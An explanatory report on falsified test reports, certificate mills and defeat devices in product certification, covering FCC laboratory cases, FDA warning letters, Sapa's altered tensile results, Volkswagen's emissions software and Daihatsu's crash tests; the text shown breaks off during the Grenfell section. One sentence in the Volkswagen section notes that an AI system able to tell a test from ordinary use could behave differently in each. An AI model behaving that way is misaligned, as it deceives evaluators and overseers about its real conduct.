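# Falsified test reports and certificate mills: how product certification is corrupted, which controls work, and what follows for AI evaluation

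## How testing and certification are meant to work

Conformity assessment is any procedure that shows that a product, process or organisation meets a requirement set by a law, a technical standard or a contract. Governments require it before many goods can be sold, including radios, cars, building materials and medical devices, and large buyers often require it where the law does not. The buyer or regulator usually receives a document. This may be a test report, which records what a laboratory measured on a sample, or a certificate, which is a certifier's statement that the product or organisation meets the requirement.

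People rely on test reports and certificates because they cannot see the property they care about. A builder can check the thickness of an insulation panel with a ruler but can only find out how it burns by destroying it. Measuring stray radio emissions takes a special test site and calibrated receivers. Buyers often have no reason to check, since a transmitter that operates outside its frequencies mostly causes interference for the neighbours. Regulators do, but none has the staff to test every model that arrives at a port, so they accept other people's test results under certain conditions.

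### Who checks, and what they check

The maker can test its own product and declare that it complies. A customer can check its supplier, as carmakers do when they send auditors into a parts factory. In third-party assessment, an outside body does the work, and its only stake in the product is its fee. Here, "tester" means any such outside body, whether it tests, inspects, audits or certifies, and "client" means the firm under assessment, which usually pays the fee.

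In testing, a laboratory takes a sample, follows a written method and records numbers. In inspection, an inspector examines an item, a shipment or a building site, and relies more on judgement. A test result applies to one specimen on one day, whereas a certificate covers every unit of a model, or everything an organisation does over several years. The certification body bases that broader claim on reviewing reports or sending auditors. An accreditation body examines the organisations that do this work and formally finds that they are competent and impartial.

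The main standards for testers come from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and its electrical counterpart, the IEC:

- ISO/IEC 17025 is for testing and calibration laboratories.
- ISO/IEC 17020 is for inspection bodies.
- ISO/IEC 17065 is for bodies that certify products, processes and services.
- ISO/IEC 17021-1 is for bodies that certify management systems, meaning the procedures by which an organisation runs, for example, its quality control.
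- ISO/IEC 17011 is for the accreditation bodies.

The phrase "ISO certified" misleads many people. ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone or accredit certifiers, as its *How to verify an accredited certification* explains. A management-system certificate is also no evidence that a particular product passed a test, since the auditor looked at how the factory runs. Ramaley's *The ISO-Burg* reports 2.4 million valid management-system certificates across 16 standards, a count taken from ISO's own survey.

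### One radio device on its way to the US market

If a firm in Shenzhen wants to sell a Bluetooth speaker in the United States, the regulator is the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which mainly aims to prevent interference with other radio users but also enforces limits on human exposure to radio energy. The FCC's *Approval Guide* describes two procedures. The lighter one, the Supplier's Declaration of Conformity, is open to products such as a computer monitor with no transmitter. The product must still be tested, but the laboratory needs neither accreditation nor the FCC's approval. The laboratory must keep proper records, and no "prohibited entity" may own, control or direct it. Under the FCC's rules, prohibited entities include foreign adversaries and the companies on several US government blacklists. A responsible party in the United States holds the file and sends the FCC nothing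 unless the FCC asks. A Bluetooth speaker transmits, so it needs the second procedure, certification, which the FCC calls its most rigorous process.

The firm first chooses a laboratory, pays it and sends it a speaker. The FCC's rules (*Equipment Authorization Procedures*, in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations) require the laboratory to be accredited to ISO/IEC 17025 by an accreditation body that the FCC accepts, and to be reassessed at least every two years. The FCC must also recognize the laboratory, which means agreeing to accept its results, and can withdraw that recognition. Engineers run the speaker through its radio channels and measure what it emits. Their report must identify the test method, the date, the place and the unit tested, with a serial number if there is one. Whoever performed or supervised the tests signs the data and attests that they are accurate.

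In the ordinary course of things, nobody else outside the firm handles the speaker before it goes on sale.

The file then goes to a Telecommunication Certification Body, or TCB, a private certifier that the FCC has authorised to approve equipment in its name. The firm chooses the TCB and pays again; TCBs may set their own fees. The reviewer receives the test report, a block diagram and schematics, photographs of the speaker inside and out, the user manual, and a signed statement from the applicant that everything in the application is true to the best of its knowledge. The reviewer uses these to decide whether the speaker complies. A TCB may ask for a sample, and may even do the original testing itself, since it must also hold laboratory accreditation. But the rules in the eCFR favour reviewing documents over repeating tests. A TCB's decisions must typically rest on tests of "no more than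 one unmodified representative sample" of each product type, and it must accept data from any recognised laboratory and not repeat tests unnecessarily. This is sensible, because accrediting the laboratories would be a waste of money if every certifier measured everything again.

When the TCB is satisfied, it uploads the file to the FCC's database and issues the grant there. The grant names both the TCB and the FCC as the issuing authority. FCC staff receive an electronic copy of the application beforehand, but they normally make no decision on it. For certain new technologies, the TCB must first ask the FCC for guidance, and the FCC may then request a sample and test it. For an ordinary speaker, the FCC is meant to see only the paperwork. When it set up the TCB system in 1998, the FCC expected to spend less effort on applications and to "redirect resources toward enforcement of the rules",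 according to its *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026).

The grant is based on one sample speaker but covers every later speaker that is "identical" to it, which the rules define as identical within the variation expected from mass production. The FCC or the TCB can set the grant aside within 30 days; after that, the FCC has to go through a formal revocation. TCBs must also retest some of the products they have certified. Shoppers see a label with an FCC identifier and can look up the parts of the file that are not confidential.

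The laboratory and the certifier are often on different continents. In 2024, by the FCC's figures, laboratories in the United States tested 3.6% of the devices that received an FCC identifier, and laboratories in countries with a mutual recognition agreement tested another 12.5%. Laboratories elsewhere, mostly in China, tested the remaining 84% or so. Reuters' *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026) puts China's share in 2025 at 82%. The certifiers are all in the United States or partner countries. In an April 2026 draft of the order on Chinese labs, the FCC counted 39 certifiers, 23 in the United States and 16 across seven partners. The typical reviewer therefore reads about a device and a test bench thousands of kilometres away without having seen either.

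### The European route, and cars

In the European Union, the same speaker would probably be sold on the basis of the maker's own declaration. A maker that fully applies the EU's harmonised standards for radio equipment may assess its product itself, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. If it departs from those standards, or none exist, it must use a notified body, which is a certification body that a member state has designated to assess products under EU law. The maker chooses and pays the notified body, which can be in any member state. For riskier goods, such as implants, the law always requires a notified body. In all these cases, no public authority approves the individual product. Vehicle models, however, do need a public authority's approval. The maker presents a specimen of the model to a technical service, which tests it or watches the maker test it, and the approval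 authority of one member state then issues an approval that the other states must accept. For car safety in the United States, by contrast, makers certify their own vehicles, and the government checks some of them after they are on sale.

### Mutual recognition and Global ACI

Accreditation bodies evaluate each other so that countries can trust reports and certificates accredited abroad. Evaluators from other countries' bodies check a candidate body against ISO/IEC 17011. If it passes, it signs an arrangement under which the signatories treat each other's accredited reports and certificates as technically equivalent. According to the regional association European Accreditation, this means exporters don't need to have their goods tested or certified again in each importing country.

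Until the end of 2025, two world associations ran these arrangements. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) covered testing, calibration and inspection, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) mainly covered certification. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated took over from both on 1 January 2026. It is a not-for-profit society that registered in New Zealand in December 2024, though HKAS (2026), Hong Kong's accreditation service, dates its establishment to October 2019. It has used the shorter name Global ACI since April (Global ACI, 2026).

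The merger changed the organisation much more than the method. According to Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026), one Multilateral Recognition Arrangement replaces the two earlier ones and has the same scope. Existing accreditations carry over, and six regional groups still support the peer evaluations. The old ILAC and IAF marks stay valid until members have fully adopted a common mark, which Global ACI aims to launch on 1 May 2027 (*Newsletter*). An IAF mark therefore doesn't make a certificate out of date, and older documents that mention ILAC or IAF describe essentially the present system.

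Lithuania's signature sheet, part of Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Multilateral Recognition Arrangement*, lists the activities covered and the ISO/IEC standard for each. The signatory agrees to abide by the terms "to the best of our ability". The arrangement is a commitment among professional peers with no inspectorate overseeing it, though how well it catches bad testers is a separate question.

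It also does not oblige a regulator to accept anything. Governments have their own mutual recognition agreements, also abbreviated MRA, in which two states agree to accept each other's test data and sometimes, in a second phase, each other's product approvals. The FCC takes part in eight. For decades it accepted tests only from laboratories in the United States or in countries with such an agreement. It dropped that condition in 2015, and more than 75% of testing ended up in countries that refuse any reciprocal deal, according to a statement by the FCC's chairman.

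Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to revoke FCC restrictions on China-based testing, certification bodies* (2026) reports that the FCC voted on 29 October 2026 to stop recognising laboratories, certification bodies and laboratory accreditation bodies in China and other economies it considers non-reciprocal, starting on 1 December 2028. China's commerce ministry disputes the FCC chairman's version of events. It says that China repeatedly proposed talks on a mutual recognition agreement and that the American side responded negatively. The vote shows that a laboratory can be accredited without being recognised. A good laboratory in Shenzhen could keep its ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation in 2029 and still be of no use to a firm that wants to sell speakers in America.

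### Where falsehood can enter

The speaker's route has four points at which a false statement can get in.

The sample may not represent what the manufacturer sells. The manufacturer usually picks the unit, so it can send a golden sample, a specimen prepared for the test that differs from the production model. Or it can send an ordinary unit with a defeat device, a feature that makes the product behave better when it detects a test. In either case, the certificate will be wrong even if the laboratory measures correctly and reports its results honestly, and the certifier will find no sign of the problem in the file.

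A laboratory can test the right product but measure it badly, by using the wrong method, a poorly calibrated instrument or a setting that keeps the speaker's emissions low. Some of this is incompetence, which accreditation mainly exists to prevent, but outsiders can find it hard to tell incompetence from a favour to the client.

A test report can misstate what the laboratory measured or describe a test that never took place. A laboratory can invent numbers or copy them from another product's report, and someone can alter a genuine report after the laboratory has signed it. Accreditation does not rule this out. The FCC's *Order Instituting Proceeding to Withdraw Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026) tentatively finds that an accredited laboratory in Dongguan submitted 33 incorrect or falsified reports, with the same reports used for entirely different products. A TCB reviewer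 who read only one of these reports would have had to notice that its plausible numbers belonged to a different product.

Finally, a certifier can approve a file it barely read, or certify a factory its auditors never properly examined. A body that makes a business of this is called a certificate mill. A forger can also print a certificate without involving a certifier. The danger is greater for management systems than for the speaker, because certifying them often involves no laboratory measurement, so the certificate is only as reliable as the audit.

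## How laboratories produce false test reports

A false test report only has to look like a real one, with the usual layout, believable numbers and a signature. The quickest way to make one is to edit an existing report. Putting another product's measurements into a new report takes a little longer, and making up readings usually takes longer still. Running a real test and changing the result after the product fails takes the most work.

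### Editing a finished report

A seller or middleman can falsify a test report without the laboratory's involvement by opening a genuine report, usually a PDF, and changing the model number, the date or a failing figure. The laboratory may have done honest work and not know that its name is on the altered version. A suspicious buyer can send the document to the laboratory and ask whether it is genuine. This check takes little effort and works unless the laboratory itself forged the report.

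Laboratories edit old reports too, mostly for good reasons. The description of the method and the list of equipment barely change from one Bluetooth product to the next, so an engineer opens the last report and replaces whatever is different. If the engineer leaves the old measurements in, deliberately or by mistake, the new report is false.

### Copying another product's data

SLG-CPC Test Laboratory, the Dongguan laboratory with the 33 suspect reports, had the credentials the FCC requires. The American Association for Laboratory Accreditation had accredited it, and the FCC had recognised it in October 2021. By June 2026, its reports had supported about 300 applications for equipment authorization. The laboratory had filed every report with the required signed statement that the data were accurate.

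On 27 March 2026 an FCC engineer emailed the laboratory's manager about four groups of products whose test reports shared identical data. One group had five products. The laboratory replied in mid-April and did not dispute this. It volunteered 21 more product IDs for which it had submitted "identical reports", and gave the root cause as "inadequate, non-systematic review procedures carried out by review staff".

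In its order of 9 June, the FCC sorts the 33 reports into 14 groups of products. Three product IDs appear twice in the list, so it covers 30 different products. The four groups from the March email account for 12 of the 33 entries, so the other 21 apparently come from the laboratory's search of its own files. The 33 reports are roughly a tenth of the work that SLG-CPC had done for FCC applications. The count is best read as a minimum, since a laboratory in this position has little reason to search more thoroughly than it must.

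The laboratory's explanation of poor review accounts for why nobody noticed the copied data, but somebody had put one product's measurements into another product's report before a reviewer saw it. The FCC has not settled whether that person meant to deceive. It tentatively calls the conduct willful, but in US administrative law the word also covers "careless disregard of statutory requirements", and the order treats the false reports as the result of either intent or such carelessness. The FCC's *In Latest ‘Bad Labs’ Move, Chairman Carr Announces Enforcement Action* (2026) is blunter and says the laboratory "conceded that it had submitted falsified reports". The order quotes the laboratory's own phrase, "improperly reused test data".

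Six weeks later the FCC opened a similar case against a much larger laboratory, Shenzhen STS Test Services, which had supported about 4,100 applications since the FCC recognised it in 2017. The FCC tentatively found at least 40 false or incorrect reports. Reports on a 4G smartphone and two car diagnostic tools contained the same data, as did reports on a pair of wireless earbuds and a mini PC. The laboratory's quality director blamed engineers who had reused a report template without replacing the attached data and images, and reviewers who had missed the mistake as the caseload grew.

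The quality director also wrote that the original records and the data in the test software contained duplicates. If the only mistake had been an ordinary office error, an old attachment in a new report, the original records should have held the right measurements. The reply's English is awkward and may mean something less damaging, but on a plain reading the copying was not limited to the template.

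Forty of STS's 4,100 reports is about 1%, versus about 10% at SLG-CPC. The lower rate doesn't show that STS was more honest, because SLG-CPC went through its own files, while the FCC did not say how many of the STS reports its staff had compared.

Neither order removed a laboratory from the programme. The June order gave SLG-CPC until 14 July, 35 days, to explain why it should keep its recognition. In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Withdraws Recognition of Testing Lab Filing False Test Results* calls the withdrawal "pending", despite its headline. A week after the deadline, the FCC's *Chairman Carr Announces National Security Enforcement Actions* (2026) still described the case as a proceeding the agency had begun. The FCC does not appear to have published a final decision since. On 13 November 2026, it withdrew recognition from another laboratory, the Shenzhen branch of SGS-CSTC. D'Attaray's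 *FCC Removes Chinese Lab From Device Testing Program Over State-Owned Stake* (2026) reports that the reason was a Chinese state-owned company's 15% stake, not false data.

### Inventing readings

A laboratory can also report numbers for a test it never ran. In October 2026 the environmental authorities in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province, passed a tip about a local testing company to the city's market regulator. The regulator found that the company had issued 118 false environmental test reports and had made more than 300,000 yuan from its offences, according to a Hunan news site (仝, 2026, *伪造118份环境检测报告，湖南一检测公司负责人涉刑*). If all of that money came from the reports, each one earned the company a little over 2,500 yuan on average, or a few hundred dollars. The county police have opened a criminal investigation, and the regulator is revoking the company's testing licence. The method the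 company used to fake the reports has not been made public.

In a separate Changsha case, the regulator found in June 2026 that another company had issued a large number of reports without doing any testing. According to 仝, the company had also obtained its licence by improper means, and the people authorised to sign its reports were attached to it in name only. In August the regulator confiscated 44,000 yuan, fined the company 99,000 yuan, cancelled its licence and put it on a public blacklist.

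Environmental testing suits this kind of fraud because nobody can repeat the measurement once, for example, the wastewater has left the factory. Products such as speakers are easier to check because someone else can buy one and test it, even if the laboratory never did.

Animal tests are nearly as hard to check afterwards, and makers of medical devices depend on them. They hire outside laboratories to show, for instance, that a material does not poison cells or cause allergic reactions. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected two such laboratories in China, Mid-Link Technology Testing in Tianjin and the Sanitation & Environment Technology Institute of Soochow University in Suzhou, which trades as SDWH. It sent each a warning letter that September. At both it found pervasive failures in data management, quality assurance, staff training and oversight, including failures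 to record and verify key research data accurately. Both had also failed to identify and record their test animals properly. The FDA cited one of the two, which it did not name in its announcement, for inadequate animal care. These findings show that the laboratories were badly run, but not that anyone made up a result.

The only detailed public evidence of made-up results concerns Mid-Link. The FDA set it out in letters dated 30 December 2024 and 26 February 2025. *FDA admonishes Chinese device testing lab for falsified studies, copied data* (Mezher, 2025) describes both letters. Some of this evidence came from cytotoxicity studies, which measure how many living cells a material damages. Mid-Link had reported identical or nearly identical results for studies from different dates.

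Other evidence came from an allergy test on guinea pigs. The laboratory weighs the animals, exposes them to an extract of the material, exposes them again some weeks later and looks for a skin reaction. Mid-Link's reports gave the same set of starting weights for different groups of animals on different dates. The last example was a study that used Bama pigs, a small Chinese breed, to test a device that reinforces a line of surgical staples. The FDA found that the bleeding assessments were implausible, and so was the weight the pigs had supposedly gained during the procedure. Someone could have copied the guinea pig weights from an earlier study. The pig data look more like someone made them up, though the FDA did not say how they arose.

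Much less is public about SDWH. In 2025 the FDA announced letters to both laboratories "after discovering data that was falsified or otherwise found to be invalid". It did not say which description applied to which laboratory, and it named no SDWH study.

The FDA now rejects all study data from both laboratories until each has dealt with its problems. Mid-Link had promised to investigate its whole operation, find out why its quality controls had failed and bring in outside experts. The FDA replied that the company had not fully answered any of the five items the agency had asked about. The FDA does not appear to have announced since then that it accepts data from either laboratory again.

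The rejection also covers any studies that the two laboratories did honestly. A device maker whose application depends on such a study has to get the evidence elsewhere, which for an animal test means new animals and weeks or months of work. The FDA holds device makers responsible for all the data they submit, even when an outside laboratory produced it.

Many devices reach the US market because the FDA finds them substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Before the two warning letters, the agency had told the industry that unreliable laboratory data, some of it from China and India, was preventing it from making that finding. It also began to review past applications and acknowledged that some affected devices might already be on the market, but it has not said how many. The problem may well extend beyond these two laboratories, because the FDA has withdrawn others from a voluntary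 accreditation scheme for device testing (ASCA) and reports concerns about the integrity of data from some of them.

### Changing readings that failed

The longest-running of these cases took place in a manufacturer's own laboratory. Sapa Profiles (later Hydro Extrusion Portland), in Portland, Oregon, made aluminium extrusions, which are long profiles formed by pushing metal through a shaped opening. Customers specified how strong the metal had to be, and the company's laboratory checked its strength with tensile tests, in which a machine pulls a strip of metal until it breaks.

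In April 2019, the US Justice Department announced a settlement with the company and described a fraud that had lasted from 1996 to 2015. Employees had changed failing results to passing ones and issued thousands of false certifications to hundreds of customers. Dennis Balius, the laboratory supervisor, led a scheme to alter results in the company's computer system. He also told employees to break the test rules, for instance by running the machines too fast or cutting the samples wrongly. The company profited by selling metal that it should have rejected, and employees' bonuses depended on production, so a failed test cost both of them money.

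Some of the metal went into joints that were supposed to break open and release the nose cone of the Taurus XL rocket. On launches in 2009 and 2011 the nose cone stayed on, and NASA lost two climate satellites, the Orbiting Carbon Observatory and Glory. NASA puts the losses at more than $700 million. The first investigations could not determine why the nose cone had not separated. In 2019 NASA concluded that faulty extrusions from Sapa were the cause. That conclusion is an engineering judgement by the customer that lost the satellites, while the company's guilty plea, to mail fraud, was about the false certifications. The company agreed to pay $46 million to NASA, the Defense Department and other customers, about a fifteenth of what NASA says it lost. Balius was sentenced to three years in prison.

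A fraud like this is harder to spot on paper than a copied report, because the sample existed, the machine ran on the day stated, and the operator was there. Only one number is wrong, and good metal could have produced it.

### What gives a false report away

Duplicate values are the clearest sign of a false report, because real measurements contain noise. If an engineer measures the same speaker twice, the two readings usually differ in the last digit. A graph of radio emissions has hundreds of points, each with its own small random error, so two graphs that match at every point almost certainly come from a single measurement.

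The guinea pig weights show how strong this evidence can be. Suppose that each group has ten animals, that the laboratory weighs them to the nearest gram, and that no single weight has more than a 1 in 40 chance of coming up. (These figures are for illustration and do not come from Mid-Link's reports.) The chance that a second group has the same ten weights, in any order, is then at most

10! × (1/40)¹⁰ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

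or about one in three billion. An investigator who compares many groups gives coincidence more chances, but not nearly enough of them. Among 1,000 groups there are about 500,000 possible pairs, and the chance of even one match is still below 1 in 5,000.

Two reports can have matching results for an innocent reason. Two products may contain the same radio module, and a laboratory may openly reuse the module's results in both reports. The second report is false if it presents the old results as measurements of the second product.

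Too little variation is a weaker sign. People who make up numbers tend to keep them close to the expected value, so the results cluster more tightly than normal variation in the instrument or the animals would allow. Tests on living cells rarely produce nearly identical results on different days, which is why the FDA objected to Mid-Link's near-identical cytotoxicity results as well as the exact copies. If a suspicious number of results lie just above the minimum strength and hardly any lie just below it, someone may have been changing failing results into passes. Skilled manufacturing can also produce tight results, so these patterns justify little more than a closer look at the original records.

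Timing can also expose a false report. One test chamber cannot hold two products at once, and an allergy test that takes several weeks cannot finish in one week. An investigator can add up the hours of testing that a laboratory's reports would have required and compare the total with what its equipment and staff could handle. STS's 4,100 applications in nearly nine years come to almost two per working day. A laboratory with several chambers could manage that, but a single chamber probably would not be enough, since one application may need several tests.

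All these checks mainly catch forgers who make little effort. To find a copied report, someone must have both reports and think to compare them, which the FCC's public filings make possible. A forger who adds a small random amount to each copied number leaves no exact duplicates, and one who changes a single failing result leaves hardly any statistical trace. Copying may dominate the FCC's list only because its staff could find it, so the known cases are probably a poor guide to how common each method is.

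### What a false report means for the product

A copied report is no evidence either way about whether the product is safe. The earbuds whose report had the same data as a mini PC's may contain a well-designed radio chip and would quite possibly pass if somebody tested them. A busy laboratory that copies data to save a day's work will do so for good products as well as bad ones. Some extra suspicion is reasonable, because a client that expects its product to fail has the most to gain from a laboratory that doesn't measure. Only new measurements could show how many of the 30 products on the SLG-CPC list break the emission limits.

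A failing result that was changed to a pass is much worse news. At Sapa, someone tested the metal and saw it fall short, but the customer received a passing result. The finished part may still hold, because engineers usually allow a margin above the strength they need, but the customer has unknowingly lost some of that margin.

The FDA can refuse a device without proving that it is harmful, because the maker has to supply reliable data before the FDA will authorise it. But the FCC's orders against SLG-CPC and STS concern the laboratories' recognition and leave in place the product approvals already granted.

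## How manufacturers get a bad product through a real test

A manufacturer can use a defeat device or a golden sample to get a certificate its product doesn't deserve, even when the laboratory does honest work. The manufacturer also usually decides who sees the results, so it can run several tests and show the certifier only the good results, and every document in the certifier's file may still be accurate.

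Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests. Daihatsu, a Japanese carmaker, altered cars before crash tests. Three companies that sold cladding panels and insulation for British tower blocks built test specimens that made their products look better, kept quiet about failures, or did both.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm the lungs and help to form smog. The American limit for the cars in this case was 0.07 grams per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre. To show that a model meets the limit, technicians put a car on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers on which the wheels turn while the car stands still. A driver then follows a speed prescribed for each second. The main American test cycle, the FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds, covers 17.8 kilometres and has a top speed of about 91 km/h.

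European researchers had already found that diesel cars on the road emitted, on average, four to seven times the legal limit. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, therefore hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesels sold in the United States. The contract was small, worth about $69,000 according to a presentation by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

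The engineers got two cars from rental agencies and one from a private owner, so no manufacturer could prepare them. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the engineers checked the cars for fault codes, fitted them with portable instruments and drove them on five routes in California. The routes covered a Los Angeles freeway, a mountain road and the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. Two of the cars were also tested on rollers at the certification laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator.

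| Car | NOx treatment | On the five road routes | FTP-75 cycle in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catalyst that stores NOx | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit |
| B | Urea injection | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km, under 40% of the limit |
| C | Urea injection | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain route | Not tested |

The engineers did not name the makes, but the university's press office later identified the two worst cars as Volkswagens (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015).

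Driving conditions probably don't explain the gap between road and laboratory emissions. The road tests began with warm engines, which should have lowered emissions, because they are normally highest after a cold start and the laboratory cycle includes one. Car A also emitted at least 15 times the limit on the central Los Angeles route, which followed, with a few changes, the streets on which engineers had originally modelled the FTP cycle. A diesel could pass on these routes with these instruments, since car C mostly did.

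These results did not prove fraud, because a badly designed exhaust system might have produced a similar pattern. Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars and looked for physical causes. Car A, for example, emitted more NOx while its soot filter was burning itself clean. On a separate trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres, car B met the limit on level stretches of highway at a steady 120 km/h.

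The real cause was in the engine software. According to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent Volkswagen in September 2015, the software tracked the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In a test on rollers, the steering wheel stays still while the car's wheels turn, and the speed follows a known curve. When the readings matched the official test, the software ran the emission controls fully. In normal driving it cut them back, and NOx emissions reached up to 40 times the standard, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Controlling NOx costs the driver money, because a storage catalyst needs regular bursts of extra fuel to clean it and urea has to be refilled.

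The university's study raised the question of the cars' road emissions, as DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* recounts. Volkswagen first told the regulators that the road results came from technical problems and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 it recalled cars for a software update. California tested the updated cars and found that they still emitted too much on the road, and that none of the company's explanations fitted the data. The EPA and California then refused to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company could explain the results. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device only then, in September 2015, because it needed the certificates.

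The first notice covered four-cylinder Volkswagen and Audi diesels from the 2009 to 2015 model years (California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*). Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015) puts the number of these cars in the United States at about 482,000. Volkswagen soon said about 11 million vehicles worldwide contained the software. The EPA later added larger Audi and Porsche models.

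### Why a published test is easy to recognise

An engine computer can easily recognise a test that always uses the same sequence of speeds. It already receives the wheel speed, steering angle and temperature for legitimate purposes, so a defeat device needs no extra sensors. Regulators still have good reasons to standardise the test and publish it. Laboratories can compare their results, engineers can design a car to meet a known requirement, and a manufacturer that fails can't complain that it got a harder test than its rival.

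The United States had added test cycles for hard acceleration and for driving with the air conditioning on. These covered more kinds of driving, but they were just as fixed and public. The country required on-road emissions measurements for heavy trucks but not for passenger cars. By then, a European Commission working group was considering two remedies, randomly generated laboratory cycles and road tests with portable instruments. A random cycle removes the known speed curve, but the steering wheel still doesn't move. A road test removes both clues that the car is being tested. The EU later adopted road tests, and it now also requires authorities to retest cars already on sale. Anything that can distinguish a test from ordinary use, including an AI system, can behave differently in each.

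### Daihatsu's crash tests

In April 2023, after someone alerted an outside body, the Toyota subsidiary Daihatsu admitted that it had altered cars for side-impact tests on four models for foreign markets. Staff had cut notches into the back of the plastic door trim so that it would break without leaving sharp edges, and the production cars had no such notches. In Japan, a government examiner attends some approval tests, and the manufacturer runs others itself and files the results. On 19 May, Daihatsu also admitted that it had filed the result of a left-side collision test on two hybrid models as the result for the right side.

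Four days before that second admission, in response to the April case, Daihatsu had appointed an independent committee of two lawyers, one of them a former judge, and a former transport ministry official. The committee examined both cases and searched for similar ones. It interviewed 147 people and got survey answers from 3,642. Its summary report, by 貝阿彌, 仁科 and 中山 (2023), in *調査報告書（概要版）*, lists 174 further irregularities:

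- In 28 cases staff improperly modified or adjusted the car or the test equipment.
- In 143 cases they put false information in the report that went to the authorities.
- In 3 cases they fabricated, reused or altered the original test data.

The earliest irregularities in Daihatsu's certification applications dated from 1989, and the number rose from 2014 onwards. They involved 64 models and three engines, according to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023), and Toyota sold 22 of the models.

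Most of Daihatsu's irregularities were false reports, but the 28 modifications involved real cars in real crashes. The most serious involved side airbags, which the car's control unit must set off itself when it senses the collision in a side-impact test. For some tests in 2014 and 2015, Daihatsu had not finished developing the unit, so staff set off the airbags with a timer. Such a test can show how well an inflated airbag protects a dummy, but not whether the airbag would inflate in a crash.

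Not every falsehood made the car look better. In a pedestrian-protection test on the Copen sports car, the impact speed was above the permitted range, which made the test harder. The car passed anyway, but staff reported a lower speed to avoid explaining the deviation.

In November 1998, staff falsified the result of a frontal crash test even though an examiner was present. The vehicle was a Hijet truck without airbags, so the dummy's head could hit part of the cabin and produce an abnormal reading, which might fail a truck that staff believed was safe. They had already prepared head-acceleration data from a rehearsal. After the crash, they substituted it for the real data in the measuring system, printed the result and handed it to the examiner.

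Kaiami and colleagues describe the people who did these things as ordinary employees in a desperate position. Daihatsu prided itself on developing cars quickly and planned its schedules as if nothing would go wrong. Certification tests came last, so design delays used up the time for them. Crash tests destroy the car, and the company limited the number of cars available to save money, so the testers often had only one chance to pass. Since 2013, for many crash tests, a single department had run the test, written up the results and prepared the report for the authorities. Nobody outside that department checked the documents against each other.

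The committee found almost no involvement above group leader, but it put the main blame on the executives. In 2019 and 2020 staff had warned a meeting attended by top management that the test cars differed from the production cars and that fixing this would take longer. Management added two weeks to the schedule. Daihatsu's internal reporting system received 1,968 submissions between 2011 and mid-2023, and the committee found none that pointed to the fraud, apart from a few suggestions about underlying causes. Toyota said it deeply regretted that the models it ordered from Daihatsu might have burdened Daihatsu.

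The committee had left Daihatsu to determine whether the cars were legal. In December 2023 Toyota reported that only one case might break the rules. It concerned whether the doors of the Cast and the Toyota version of the car would unlock after a side impact. TÜV Rheinland Japan, an outside tester, had confirmed Daihatsu's checks on the rest.

Japan's transport ministry, 国土交通省 (2024), then spent almost three weeks inspecting Daihatsu. It confirmed the 142 irregularities that the company had reported for the Japanese market and found 14 more: nine improper modifications of test cars and five uses of the wrong test equipment. In January 2024 it revoked the type approval of three small trucks whose airbags Daihatsu staff had also set off by timer: the Daihatsu Gran Max, Toyota Town Ace and Mazda Bongo. This was only the third time the ministry had revoked an approval in this way, according to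 Jiji Press' *ダイハツの型式指定取り消し 認証不正、トラック3車種* (2024).

The ministry also checked every affected model except one still in development. In the final results, published in 国土交通省's *ダイハツ工業の不正事案に係る基準適合性の確認結果について* (2024), 42 of 45 models and all four engines met the standards. The three trucks failed over the standard for preventing fuel leaks in a rear-end collision, not over their airbags, and the ministry told Daihatsu to recall them. Toyota's December statement had not mentioned fuel leaks. The irregularity behind this failure may have been among the 14 that the ministry found later, so the company's own review may not have covered it.

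The staff who believed that the cars were good enough turned out to be right about 42 of the 45 models. Buyers of the other three, about one in fifteen, had trucks that could leak fuel after a crash, and nobody could have identified those models from the paperwork.

Japan's transport ministry ordered 85 manufacturers besides Daihatsu to investigate themselves, and five reported irregularities: Mazda, Yamaha Motor, Honda, Suzuki and Daihatsu's parent company, Toyota (国土交通省's *型式指定申請における不正行為の有無等に関する調査報告結果について* (2024)).

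Manufacturers prepare special samples for factory auditors as well as laboratories. The French company PIP, for example, filled its breast implants with industrial silicone and hid this from its certifier.

### The products sold for Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a fire in Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. It spread so fast mainly because of the outer cladding, which was made of panels with a polyethylene core between two thin sheets of aluminium. Arconic made the panels in France. Most of the insulation behind them was a foam board made by Celotex, and a small amount was K15, a foam made by Kingspan. The public inquiry's final report includes a volume on how these companies tested and sold their products (Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan (2024), in *The testing and marketing of key products*).

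#### Arconic withheld a failure

Builders could rivet Arconic's flat panels to a wall, or a fabricator could fold them into shallow trays, called cassettes, that hang on rails. In December 2004 the French building laboratory CSTB tested both forms by exposing them to a burner and measuring the heat they gave off. The riveted panels appeared to earn a European class B. The laboratory stopped the cassette test after 850 seconds because the heat output had passed 400 kilowatts. According to the fire report, the cassette results could not support a classification but gave an idea of how the product would behave in a fire.

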